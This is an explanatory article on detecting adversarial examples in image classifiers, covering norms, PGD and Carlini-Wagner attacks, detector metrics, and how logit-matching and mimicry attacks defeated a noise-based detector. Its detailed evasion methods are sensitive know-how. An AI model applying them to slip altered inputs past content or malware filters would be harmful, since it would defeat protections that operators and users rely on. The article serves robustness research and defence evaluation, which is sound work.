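# Detecting and rejecting adversarial examples in image classifiers: the main kinds of detector, attacks on a few pixels, and inputs no attacker has altered

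## Adversarial examples, detectors and the option to refuse

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the standard case, a person sees the same truck in a photograph before and after the change, but the classifier labels the altered picture a frog. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers, and researchers have since produced it in speech, text and program files. The practical worry is mostly that attackers will get past filters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention a malware scanner that lets through a malicious file, a content filter that lets through an explicit image and an ad blocker that lets through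 an advertisement. They also mention the often-cited example of a car that misreads a road sign, though they doubt that real attackers would have much financial reason to cause this.

One defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images until it labels them correctly. This makes the classifier more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network this way that labelled 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under their strongest attack.

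A detector is a test, added to an unchanged classifier, that decides whether someone has tampered with the input. If it finds tampering, the system refuses to give a label. Detection looks easier than correct classification because the detector doesn't have to work out what the picture showed before the tampering. Much of the research on detectors is about whether it really is easier.

### Scores, labels and the size of a change

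An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. The vector of activation values at an intermediate layer is called a hidden-layer representation, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the logits are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the label is cat. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one class against the other, which here is 1 for cat against dog. An attacker who wants the label dog has to push that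 difference below zero.

The definition needs a limit on how much an attacker can change, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a photograph of a dog. Researchers usually state the limit as a norm, a measure of the size of the change. For example, suppose an image has four grey pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white, and an attacker changes them by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, which is 2. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, which is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, which is 0.4.

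The choice of norm matters more than this toy case suggests. Here are two changes to a CIFAR-10 image:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 pixels | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 pixel | 1.73 | 1 |

The shift of every value and the single white pixel are practically the same size by L2 distance. The shift is a dense attack, which changes most pixels by a small amount under an L2 or L-infinity limit. The white pixel is a sparse attack, which keeps to an L0 limit and often changes each chosen pixel by a large amount. There are two ways to measure L0 distance in colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, while an older attack that they compare with their own counts each colour separately, so one pixel may count as three changes.

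Carlini and Wagner needed only small changes to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assign every test image they tried to a randomly chosen wrong class. Their L0 attack altered 13 pixels on average. Their L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.33, and their L-infinity attack needed an average distance of 0.013, or about three brightness levels out of 255. They do not consider any of the three norms a perfect measure of how similar images look to people.

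### How an attack finds the change

Attackers use the gradient, which engineers also use to train networks. In training, a loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change if each of the 3,072 input numbers increased slightly.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, looks for the worst image within a fixed limit. It starts from a random point near the original image x and repeats one step:

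x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here y is the true label, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. Each colour value moves up or down by α, whichever raises the loss, and Π then moves any value outside the limit back to the edge. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 levels out of 255 and the usual step is 2. A value that starts at 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is at 107, another step up takes it to 109, and Π returns it to 108. Because a search like this could easily stop at a poor solution, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better.

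The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. In its L2 form it searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

The term ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 size of the change, and f measures how far the target class's logit is below the leading one. In the cat and dog example, f starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two logits are equal. If κ is zero, there is no benefit in changing the image further. With a larger κ, the attack continues until dog's logit exceeds cat's by κ, which produces an example that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to ‖δ‖². The label never changes if c is too small, and the image changes more than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner find c by binary search, with a full run of gradient descent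 at each value. They use logits because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the image, which leaves almost no gradient to follow. The L2 attack spreads its changes over the image, so an attacker with an L0 limit needs an additional method for choosing pixels.

### A score, a threshold and a refusal

A detector computes a score for each input and refuses the input if the score is above a threshold. In *Learning to Verify*, for example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the true labels of attacked images. The score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels a picture "frog" and the verifier assigns "frog" a probability of 8%, the score is 0.92. They set a threshold for each class by running unaltered images through both networks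 and taking the value that 95% of the scores for that class fall below.

That procedure fixes the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, at about 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative alone, and overall accuracy is even less informative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a survey of ten early detectors, Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be useful, if it never flags a normal image, or worthless. They recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

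Many papers report the AUC instead, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing gives 50%. Because the AUC averages over every threshold, including those at which the detector would refuse half of all normal inputs, it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far used PGD against the classifier and verifier together on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 79%, but the detection rate was 39% at a 5% false positive rate and 22% at 1%.

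### Keeping accounts when the system may refuse

For a plain classifier, accuracy under attack is the share of images it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. A system with a detector can also reject an image, so its error rate is no longer 100% minus its accuracy, as *GAT* (2019), a paper on detectors built one per class, notes. Rejecting an altered image counts as handling it, since the image then does no harm, but rejecting a normal image counts against the system because a legitimate user gets no answer.

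*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) combines both rules in one definition. A system is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered version correctly and, for every altered version within the limit, either gives the correct label or rejects. Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of images that meet this definition. For example, a system given 100 unaltered photographs might label 90 correctly, mislabel five and reject five, so ten have already failed. An attacker then tries every permitted change to the other 90. For 30 of them, some altered version gets past the detector with a wrong label. For another 56, the detector rejects every version that fools the classifier. For the last four, no version fools the classifier or triggers a rejection. Robust accuracy with rejection is therefore 60%, but it would be 4% if rejections counted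 as errors. Because the unaltered image must be labelled correctly, a system can't score 100% by rejecting everything.

The definition still lets a system reject even infinitesimal changes without penalty, as *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) observes. A detector that rejected every image with a trace of added noise would go unpenalized, although ordinary cameras and file compression routinely add noise. The paper proposes penalizing rejections according to the size of the change, with a penalty that never rises as the change grows. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that some systems can refuse noisy images, while others have to label them.

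None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, which may matter most to whoever runs the system. Suppose 1,000,000 images arrive and attackers have altered 100 of them. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the altered images and 9,999 of the normal ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer networks and concluded that false alarms limit what an intrusion detection system can do more than missed intrusions do.

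Laboratory figures tend to obscure the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, on a test set in which half the images are adversarial. The detector in the example above would have 99% precision on such a set. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the actual mix of traffic, and 77% of the security researchers who answered its survey agreed that papers in their field often neglect this. The precision a detector needs depends on the consequences of a refusal. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on synthetic voices and video, gives the example of a bank that calls a customer back before a large transfer. The bank can tolerate many more false alarms than a service that blocks routine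 calls.

### What the attacker knows

Every detection rate depends on an assumption about what the attacker knows. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector, since an attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector.

An oblivious attack is of that sort. The attacker runs PGD or Carlini-Wagner against the classifier alone, and the researcher then checks how many of the results the detector flags. A black-box attacker knows or suspects that there is a detector but cannot look inside it. This attacker can send queries and learn from the answers, or can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector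 works and designs the attack to defeat both it and the classifier. In the strongest version, a white-box attack, the attacker also has all the weights. The attacker usually adds a term to the loss so that each gradient step pushes the image towards both a wrong label and a low detector score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's other detector paper, *GraphRectify* (2026), runs all four attacks in its final evaluation this way.

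Only an adaptive attack tests a claim of security. Anyone with a reason to attack also has a reason to find out about the defence, and security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay safe even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets the attacker's minimum access as knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm and the ability to send queries. Carlini and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner had included one in their 2017 survey to show that some detectors failed even that test, and the 2019 paper records their regret at not making this clear, since others had begun citing the survey to support weak evaluations.

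The gap between the two kinds of test is still large in current work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors directly, using each detector's own score, on three collections of photographs. The detectors accepted between 97% and 100% of the adversarial examples. One detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.55%, meaning that almost every attacked image was scored as less suspicious than almost every normal one. Their own verifier, trained against such attacks, did much better but still accepted 51% to 57% of the L-infinity examples.

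When a defence withstands an adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack, because a poor attack can fail even against a weak defence. Some defences, for example, make the gradient unhelpful, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although the designers of nearly all the defences had run adaptive tests of their own. They fitted known techniques to each defence, using a better loss in some cases and, in others, a different search method or a focus on the most important components.

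### Four families and the question they share

Detectors come in many designs, including four families that look for different signs of an attack. Noise tests add random noise to the input and measure how the log-odds between classes shift, on the premise that noise moves an attacked image's scores back towards its true class. Two-channel checks record which values each layer usually takes on normal inputs and how those values usually lead to the next layer's, then flag any input that departs from either pattern. One-per-class ensembles train a separate binary detector for each class to distinguish genuine members from images an attacker has altered so that the classifier assigns them to that class. Distance and density tests compare an input's hidden-layer representation with those of normal training images, and flag the input if its representation is far from them or in a sparsely populated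 region.

Each family of detectors relies on some trace that attacks leave behind. An adaptive attacker can look for adversarial examples without that trace. The search will fail if all adversarial examples have the trace, but it may succeed if only the attacks used to build and test the detector leave it. Training a detector on normal images alone does not solve this problem, because its designer still has to guess how attacked images will differ. After their survey, Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody knew of any intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

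Designers now often check whether a detector relies on traces specific to one attack by training it on that attack and testing it on others. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies networks that process images and text together, trains a detector on PGD examples and finds that it still separates normal images well from those produced by four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. This is evidence that the detector does not rely on a trace peculiar to PGD. But two of the four attacks use methods close to PGD's, and detecting several known attacks does not show that the detector would withstand an attacker who deliberately avoids the trace it uses.

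Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier with attacks that were both new to it and aimed at it. Under the L-infinity limit, the new attacks did no better than the PGD attack it had trained on. But against a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, at a 5% false positive rate, the verifier caught under 3% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. It was therefore more likely to refuse a normal image than an attacked one. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, it caught 62%. Part of this gap may be because the L2 limit allowed a relatively larger change to the small images. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 3.0 is well above 1.74, the most that the L-infinity limit allows, while STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels to spread the change over.

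## Detectors that test class scores under added noise

Adding faint random noise to an image usually shifts a good classifier's logits only slightly and leaves the label unchanged. An attacker's change is tuned to one image and one network, so added noise may spoil its effect. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses this difference to detect adversarial examples, with a test that needs access only to the classifier's logits.

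### From log-odds to a threshold

Let y be the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and let z be any other class. Roth and colleagues write the log-odds of z against y as

f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

where f_z(x) is the logit of class z. The label's own logit is the largest, so this number is negative, and it rises towards zero as z catches up with y. If η is a sample of random noise, the change that the noise causes is

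g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x)

On a normal image this change is usually small and positive, because noise makes the classifier a little less certain. Its typical size differs from one pair of classes to another, since a network that often confuses cats with dogs may waver more between those two than between cats and trucks. To put all pairs on one scale, Roth and colleagues take training images of class y, add noise to them many times, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the change. The score for a new image is

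ḡ_{y,z}(x) = average over η of [g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}] / σ_{y,z}

Suppose the classifier labels two pictures "frog", and the rival class is truck. The first is an unaltered frog, whose log-odds are −8 without noise and −7.6 on average with it, a change of 0.4. The second is a truck that an attacker has altered, whose log-odds go from −12 to −5, a change of 7. If the mean change for this pair of classes is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the standardised scores are (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.2 for the frog and (7 − 0.3)/0.5 = 13.4 for the truck.

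Each pair of classes has its own threshold τ_{y,z}, so a ten-class problem has 90 of them. The detector flags the image if any rival class reaches its threshold:

max over z ≠ y of [ḡ_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}] ≥ 0

The same numbers can be used to guess the true class, by choosing the class whose z exceeds its threshold by the most. In the example, truck's z exceeds a threshold of 3 by 10.4, so the system would change the label from frog to truck unless another class exceeded its threshold by more. Roth and colleagues got more accurate guesses from a small logistic-regression model for each label, which takes the scores of all the rival classes as input.

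Roth and colleagues describe the test itself as independent of the attack, and its formulas don't include one, but the thresholds do depend on the attack. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate with a false positive rate below 1% on a held-out set of normal and attacked images. They also trained the logistic-regression models on attacked images.

The full detector uses three sources of noise (uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli), each at several strengths. It makes 256 noisy copies of the image for each source and strength, runs the test on each group, and takes a majority vote. Every copy has to pass through the network, so computing time rises in proportion to the number of copies. Using only the best single source with fewer copies was about ten times faster, and Roth and colleagues saw no large drop in performance.

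### Why noise should undo an attack

The network's last layer computes each class's logit by multiplying the hidden-layer representation before it, φ(x), by that class's weight vector. The log-odds are therefore (w_z − w_y) · φ(x), and they change only when the representation moves along the direction w_z − w_y. An attacker who could edit the representation directly would push it along this direction, from the true class towards the wrong one. Real attackers can edit only pixels, but Roth and colleagues show that following the gradient has nearly the same effect. In their measurements, an attack moved the representation much further than random noise of about the same size did, and much more of the movement was along the line between the two classes.

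An attack needs a particular combination of pixel changes to do this, and most other changes of the same size do not have this effect. The attacked image also stays very close to its original. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to the usual 8 levels out of 255, its distance from the original was about 7.5% of its distance from the nearest other image in the dataset. Roth and colleagues therefore expected that noise would tend to move the representation back towards the original class, and seldom towards a third class.

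Roth and colleagues mapped a network's output around an attacked image. The vertical axis runs from the original image through the attacked one and beyond, the horizontal axis follows a random perpendicular direction, and the shading shows the probability that the network gives to the true class, averaged over many such random directions. The network misclassifies the image only inside a wedge around the line of attack, and a step sideways leads out of it. They call this wedge the adversarial cone.

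Roth and colleagues found that their PGD examples were farther from the nearest class boundary than normal images were, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This rules out the explanation that noise changes the scores of these examples because they lie close to a boundary, where any disturbance would have that effect. They also found that a system could not recover the correct label just by adding noise, because the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other rival to the wrong label but never became the highest. In the truck example, the log-odds rise by 7 but only reach −5, so the noisy copies are still labelled "frog".

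These findings describe the attacks that Roth and colleagues ran. They conjecture that common attacks find changes that noise can undo, and they leave open which kinds of network behave this way and why. The detector is secure only if an attacker cannot find any change that noise leaves intact, which is a stronger claim.

### Results against ordinary attacks

PGD reduced the accuracy of a wide ResNet, a standard image network, from 96.2% to 2.6% on CIFAR-10. The noise test flagged 99.1% of the attacked images and 0.2% of the normal ones. On two smaller networks it flagged 95.0% and 93.8% of attacked images, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. Roth and colleagues also tried five networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with pixel changes limited to 2 levels out of 255. There the test flagged between 99.6% and 99.9% of attacked images, with false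 positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

The noise test also predicted the true class well. With relabelling, the wide ResNet labelled 92.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 96.0% of normal ones correctly, compared with 55.2% and 87.3% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The comparison favours the noise test, because the attack used against it did not take the test into account, whereas PGD attacked the whole of the adversarially trained system.

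Detection was only moderately worse on attacks that the logistic-regression models had not trained on. On the seven-layer network, the test flagged 96.1% of images from an L2 version of PGD, at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images, at one of 4.8%. Relabelling accuracy dropped more, to 77.9% on the Carlini-Wagner images. Weaker attacks, including ones from which the researchers had deleted randomly chosen parts of the change to the image, were harder to detect but also fooled the classifier less often.

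Roth and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack to find changes that would still work under the noise the detector relies on. At each step of PGD, they averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise drawn from the same source that the detector uses. This technique is called expectation over transformation. Against the wide ResNet, the detection rate fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%, and accuracy after relabelling fell to 56.0%. Following the gradient through the statistical test itself worked less well. A detection rate of 71.4% looked strong at the time. The last detector that still partly worked in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 survey measures how much a network's output varies when parts of it are switched off at random, and they had reduced its detection rate to about 2% on CIFAR-10.

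### Noise fragility and overconfidence

The noise test was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. They chose it because they thought it rested on a common misconception, that a peculiarity of the examples produced by standard attacks must belong to all adversarial examples. They began by asking why the existing attacks left such a clear trace, and rearranged the statistic to find out. Leaving aside the standardisation, the average change in log-odds is the sum of two terms:

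s₁ = average over η of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)]

s₂ = f_y(x) − f_z(x)

The noise-fragility term, s₁, is large when the noisy copies tend to favour another class. The overconfidence term, s₂, is large when the network strongly prefers its label on the image without noise. An image escapes detection if the sum is small for every rival class. Here are the frog and the attacked truck again, with two more invented images added:

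| Image | Log-odds without noise | Log-odds with noise | s₁ | s₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frog | −8 | −7.6 | −7.6 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Truck altered by PGD | −12 | −5 | −5 | 12 | 7 |
| Truck altered by Carlini-Wagner | −0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Truck altered to resemble a normal frog's scores | −8 | −7.5 | −7.5 | 8 | 0.5 |

PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, so it produces images that the network mislabels with abnormally high confidence, and s₂ is too large. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the network's confidence in the wrong label is low, but even slight noise pushes the image back across, so s₁ is too large. Because the two attacks fail for opposite reasons, testing the detector on both seemed to show that it was general.

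The split also explains the 71.4%. Averaging PGD over noisy copies makes the wrong label persist under noise, which lowers s₁. But the attack still maximises a loss, so it produces excessive confidence, and s₂ stays high. Roth and colleagues had adapted the attack to the noise but had not changed its objective. Tramèr and colleagues conclude more generally that averaging over a defence's randomness is not enough when the attack optimises the wrong objective.

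### Copying the scores of a normal image

An attacker who wants both terms to look normal can copy them from an image that is normal. For each class t, Tramèr and colleagues picked one unaltered image x_t and recorded its logits. To turn a truck into a frog, they used PGD to search for an altered truck x′, within 8 levels out of 255, that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z(x) is the list of all ten logits and x_t is the chosen frog. This is a matching attack on the logits. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had introduced the method for hidden layers. The objective gives PGD a place to stop, because confidence above the real frog's makes the match worse.

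The attack fooled the classifier every time. A version of the detector with a single noise source flagged 17% of the adversarial images. The version with ten noise sources takes more computation, with thousands of passes through the network for each image, but it flagged only 10%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower rate to its thresholds, which must be more lenient for each source to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

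This first attack does not take noise into account, yet most of its images withstood noise about as well as normal ones do. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier, confidence and resistance to noise both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. The two are less closely linked in a deep network, which would explain why the detector still caught some of the images. When they also averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, the classifier was still wrong every time and the detection rate was 0%, lower than the rate for normal photographs.

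Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed nearly the same attack, but theirs copied the average for a whole class, whereas Tramèr and colleagues copied a single image. For each class they computed two profiles, the mean logits of normal images with that label and the mean logits of those images with noise added. Their logit mimicry attack alters an image to bring its logits close to the first profile and its noisy logits close to the second. It does this by minimising a weighted sum of the two distances, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. On a different network, ResNet-56, with the same limit of 8 levels, the noise test flagged at most 2.2% of the altered images at a false positive rate of 5%, and at most 0.3% at a rate of 1%.

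They mapped the adversarial cone again for both kinds of attack. Images from a Carlini-Wagner attack had the cone, as Roth and colleagues had found, but images from the mimicry attack did not and were nearly as robust to noise as normal photographs. This is the most direct evidence against the stronger claim on which the detector depends. Certain attacks produce images with the cone, but an attacker who looks for images without it can find them within the same limit.

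Hosseini and colleagues also explain why this was likely. A classifier is trained to label images correctly, and it can do so however its logits move under noise, so nothing in training ties wrong labels to one pattern of movement. They expect other detectors that rely on such incidental properties to fail against mimicry as well.

### Training a better detector on the same logits

Roth's formula is only one way to use the logits, and a learned detector might find traces the formula misses. Hosseini and colleagues also tested this, by training a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on the ten logits of an image and the average logits of its noisy copies. The network was better than the formula at catching ordinary attacks, especially when the noise was very faint. At the faintest setting and a 1% false positive rate, it caught 97.8% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared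 with 38.2% for the formula.

They then went through several rounds of attack and defence. These are the detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, with the noise at a standard deviation of about 13 levels out of 255:

| Detector | Carlini-Wagner loss | Same loss, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry | Mimicry plus an attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | not tested |
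| Neural network on the logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Neural network trained on mimicry images | not tested | not tested | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Neural network retrained over 25 rounds | not tested | not tested | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The attack in the second column of results uses the same idea as the adaptive attack of Roth and colleagues, and the neural network largely resists it. At the stricter false positive rate of 1%, though, the noise test caught only 3.6% of the images from this attack at this noise level. The test's apparent resistance to its designers' own attack therefore depended a good deal on the threshold and the strength of the noise.

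Training the detector on mimicry images helped it catch them, so those images did have a trace of their own. The attacker then added the detector's output to the mimicry loss. In the last row, Hosseini and colleagues repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector with 1,000 new images and training it further on them. The final detector caught 83.1% of the mimicry images but only 2.9% of the images made to evade it.

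Hosseini and colleagues conclude that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That goes further than their experiment, which covers one classifier, one dataset and one small detector design. But their detector could represent the noise test exactly, along with many other rules, and none of the rules it learned kept working. A defender who wants to make this kind of detector work would therefore probably need a different source of information.

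### An attacker who cannot see the weights

Both matching attacks assume that the attacker has the network's weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested the detector and eight other defences against an attacker who has some training images and can see only the labels the system returns. This attacker trains a substitute network on those labels and attacks the substitute by one of six methods. The researchers varied the attacker's share of the original training images from 1% to 100%.

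The most effective attack was related to PGD and carried momentum from one step to the next. When the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, this attack reduced an undefended network to 25.9% accuracy. With the noise test in place, the system correctly labelled or refused 57.8% of the attacked images, a gain of 31.9 percentage points and the second largest among the nine defences. The gain averaged 19.3 points across the five amounts of training data. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that refusals help indirectly, because the attacker discards refused images and so has less data for training the substitute.

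The detector also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 21 points, whereas Roth and colleagues had reported almost no loss. Mahmood and colleagues had rebuilt the detector for another network and calibrated it on much weaker attacks, limited to changes of about one brightness level, which may explain part of the difference. If rejections account for all of the lost accuracy, the detector rejected about 23% of normal images. Rejecting 23% of inputs at random would lower accuracy by the same amount and stop 23% of the successful attacks, a gain of about 17 points. So roughly half of the 31.9-point gain could have come from rejecting more images, regardless of which ones.

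The detector did worse in the same comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. The noise test lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 18 points and raised accuracy on attacked images by 2.3 points on average. Against the attacker with all the training data, the gain was 2.4 points, while refusing images at random would have gained about 17 points for the same loss of accuracy on unaltered images. By these figures, the detector refused a smaller share of attacked images than of unaltered ones. It may give some protection on CIFAR-10 against an attacker without the model's weights, but it did not on Fashion-MNIST.

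### Changing the classifier underneath

Designers still build detectors that disturb an image and check how the scores change. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes one that applies up to six image transformations instead of noise. It measures how far the prediction and the hidden-layer representations shift, and gives a high detection score when the prediction's shift is unusually large relative to that of the representations. Unlike the test of Roth and colleagues, it checks whether the scores agree with the layers beneath them, so an image that copies a normal image's logits would not automatically pass. An attacker who knew the transformations could still average over them and try to match both shifts.

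The noise test might also work better on an adversarially trained classifier. All the successful attacks on it used ordinarily trained networks, whose internal values an attacker can easily control. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared the two kinds of network by altering one photograph so that its hidden-layer representation, just before the logits, would match that of an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, they could get close to a match while the first photograph looked almost unchanged. With an adversarially trained network, getting that close required changes far larger than those the network had been trained to resist. When they removed the limit on the size of the changes, the first photograph came to look like the second.

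Tramèr and colleagues infer that their logit-matching attack would probably fail against the noise test if the classifier were adversarially trained. They leave it to readers to find out how well this combination would work and whether a better attack exists. In *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022) tried a related approach, a detector that uses the logits of both an ordinary and a robust classifier. They report that it outperformed a leading detector that had no robust classifier, but theirs is a different test, so the result does not settle how well the noise test would work with a robust classifier.

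The combination may not be secure. Engstrom and colleagues tried to match all 2,048 values of a layer in their network, while a CIFAR-10 attacker needs to match only ten logits. The logits are computed from that layer, so matching the layer would match them too, but many different representations produce the same ten logits. The attacker doesn't need an exact match either, as long as the sum of s₁ and s₂ stays below the threshold for every rival class. Tramèr and colleagues suggest building s₂ into the attack directly.

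PGD lowered the accuracy of Roth and colleagues' adversarially trained wide ResNet from about 87% to 55%. If the noise test caught every image that the attack had caused the network to mislabel, and never refused a normal image, robust accuracy with rejection against PGD would rise to about 87%. If those mislabelled images were as steady under noise as normal ones, it would stay at about 55%.

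## Detectors that check two channels inside the network

An attacker who copies a normal image's logits can get past tests that check only logits. The hidden layers hold many more numbers, and an altered image with normal logits may still produce unusual values there. In *NIC*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a detector that examines every hidden layer. NIC stands for neural-network invariant checking, where an invariant is a condition that holds whenever a system works normally. The detector checks two "channels", meaning routes by which an attack works inside the network, not the colour channels of an image.

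### Two routes to a wrong label

Each layer of a network consists of neurons with one activation value each, and a neuron counts as activated if its value is not zero. The provenance channel concerns which activated neurons in one layer lead to which activated neurons in the next. The value channel concerns how large the activations are. Ma and colleagues gave an example in their conference slides, for a network that reads handwritten digits and has two layers of four neurons:

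| Image | Values in layer 1 | Values in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Normal 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Altered image A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Altered image B | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

Image A's values resemble neither digit's in either layer, so a check on one layer would catch it. Image B is harder to catch because each of its layers looks normal by itself. Its first layer looks like a 1's and its second like a 0's, but a first layer like a 1's should lead to a second layer like a 1's.

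The idea comes from software security. An attacker can hijack a program's control flow, making it jump to instructions it should never reach from that point, or corrupt its state, making it continue with impossible values. Programmers add checks to guard against both. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers stops unless its input is zero or more and the call came from one of the two lines allowed to call it. A network's closest equivalent to a branching instruction is the activation function, which typically sets negative values to zero and so determines which neurons pass on a signal. An attack through provenance changes which neurons pass on a signal, and an attack through values changes the numbers the network computes.

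The analogy is limited because nobody can write down which activation patterns are errors, whereas a programmer knows that a negative input is one. NIC has to learn from examples which patterns are usual, and Ma and colleagues accept that its invariants are approximate. NIC may therefore reject an unusual image that the classifier labelled correctly, or miss an attack that produces ordinary activations.

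### Building the checks

For the value channel, Ma and colleagues run normal training images through the classifier and record the activation values at each layer. They then fit a one-class support vector machine to each layer's values. This method learns a border around examples of one kind without needing counterexamples. They use a radial kernel, which treats two points as less similar the farther apart they are, so the border can wrap around several separate clusters. They also replace the usual yes-or-no output with a probability that the input belongs inside the border.

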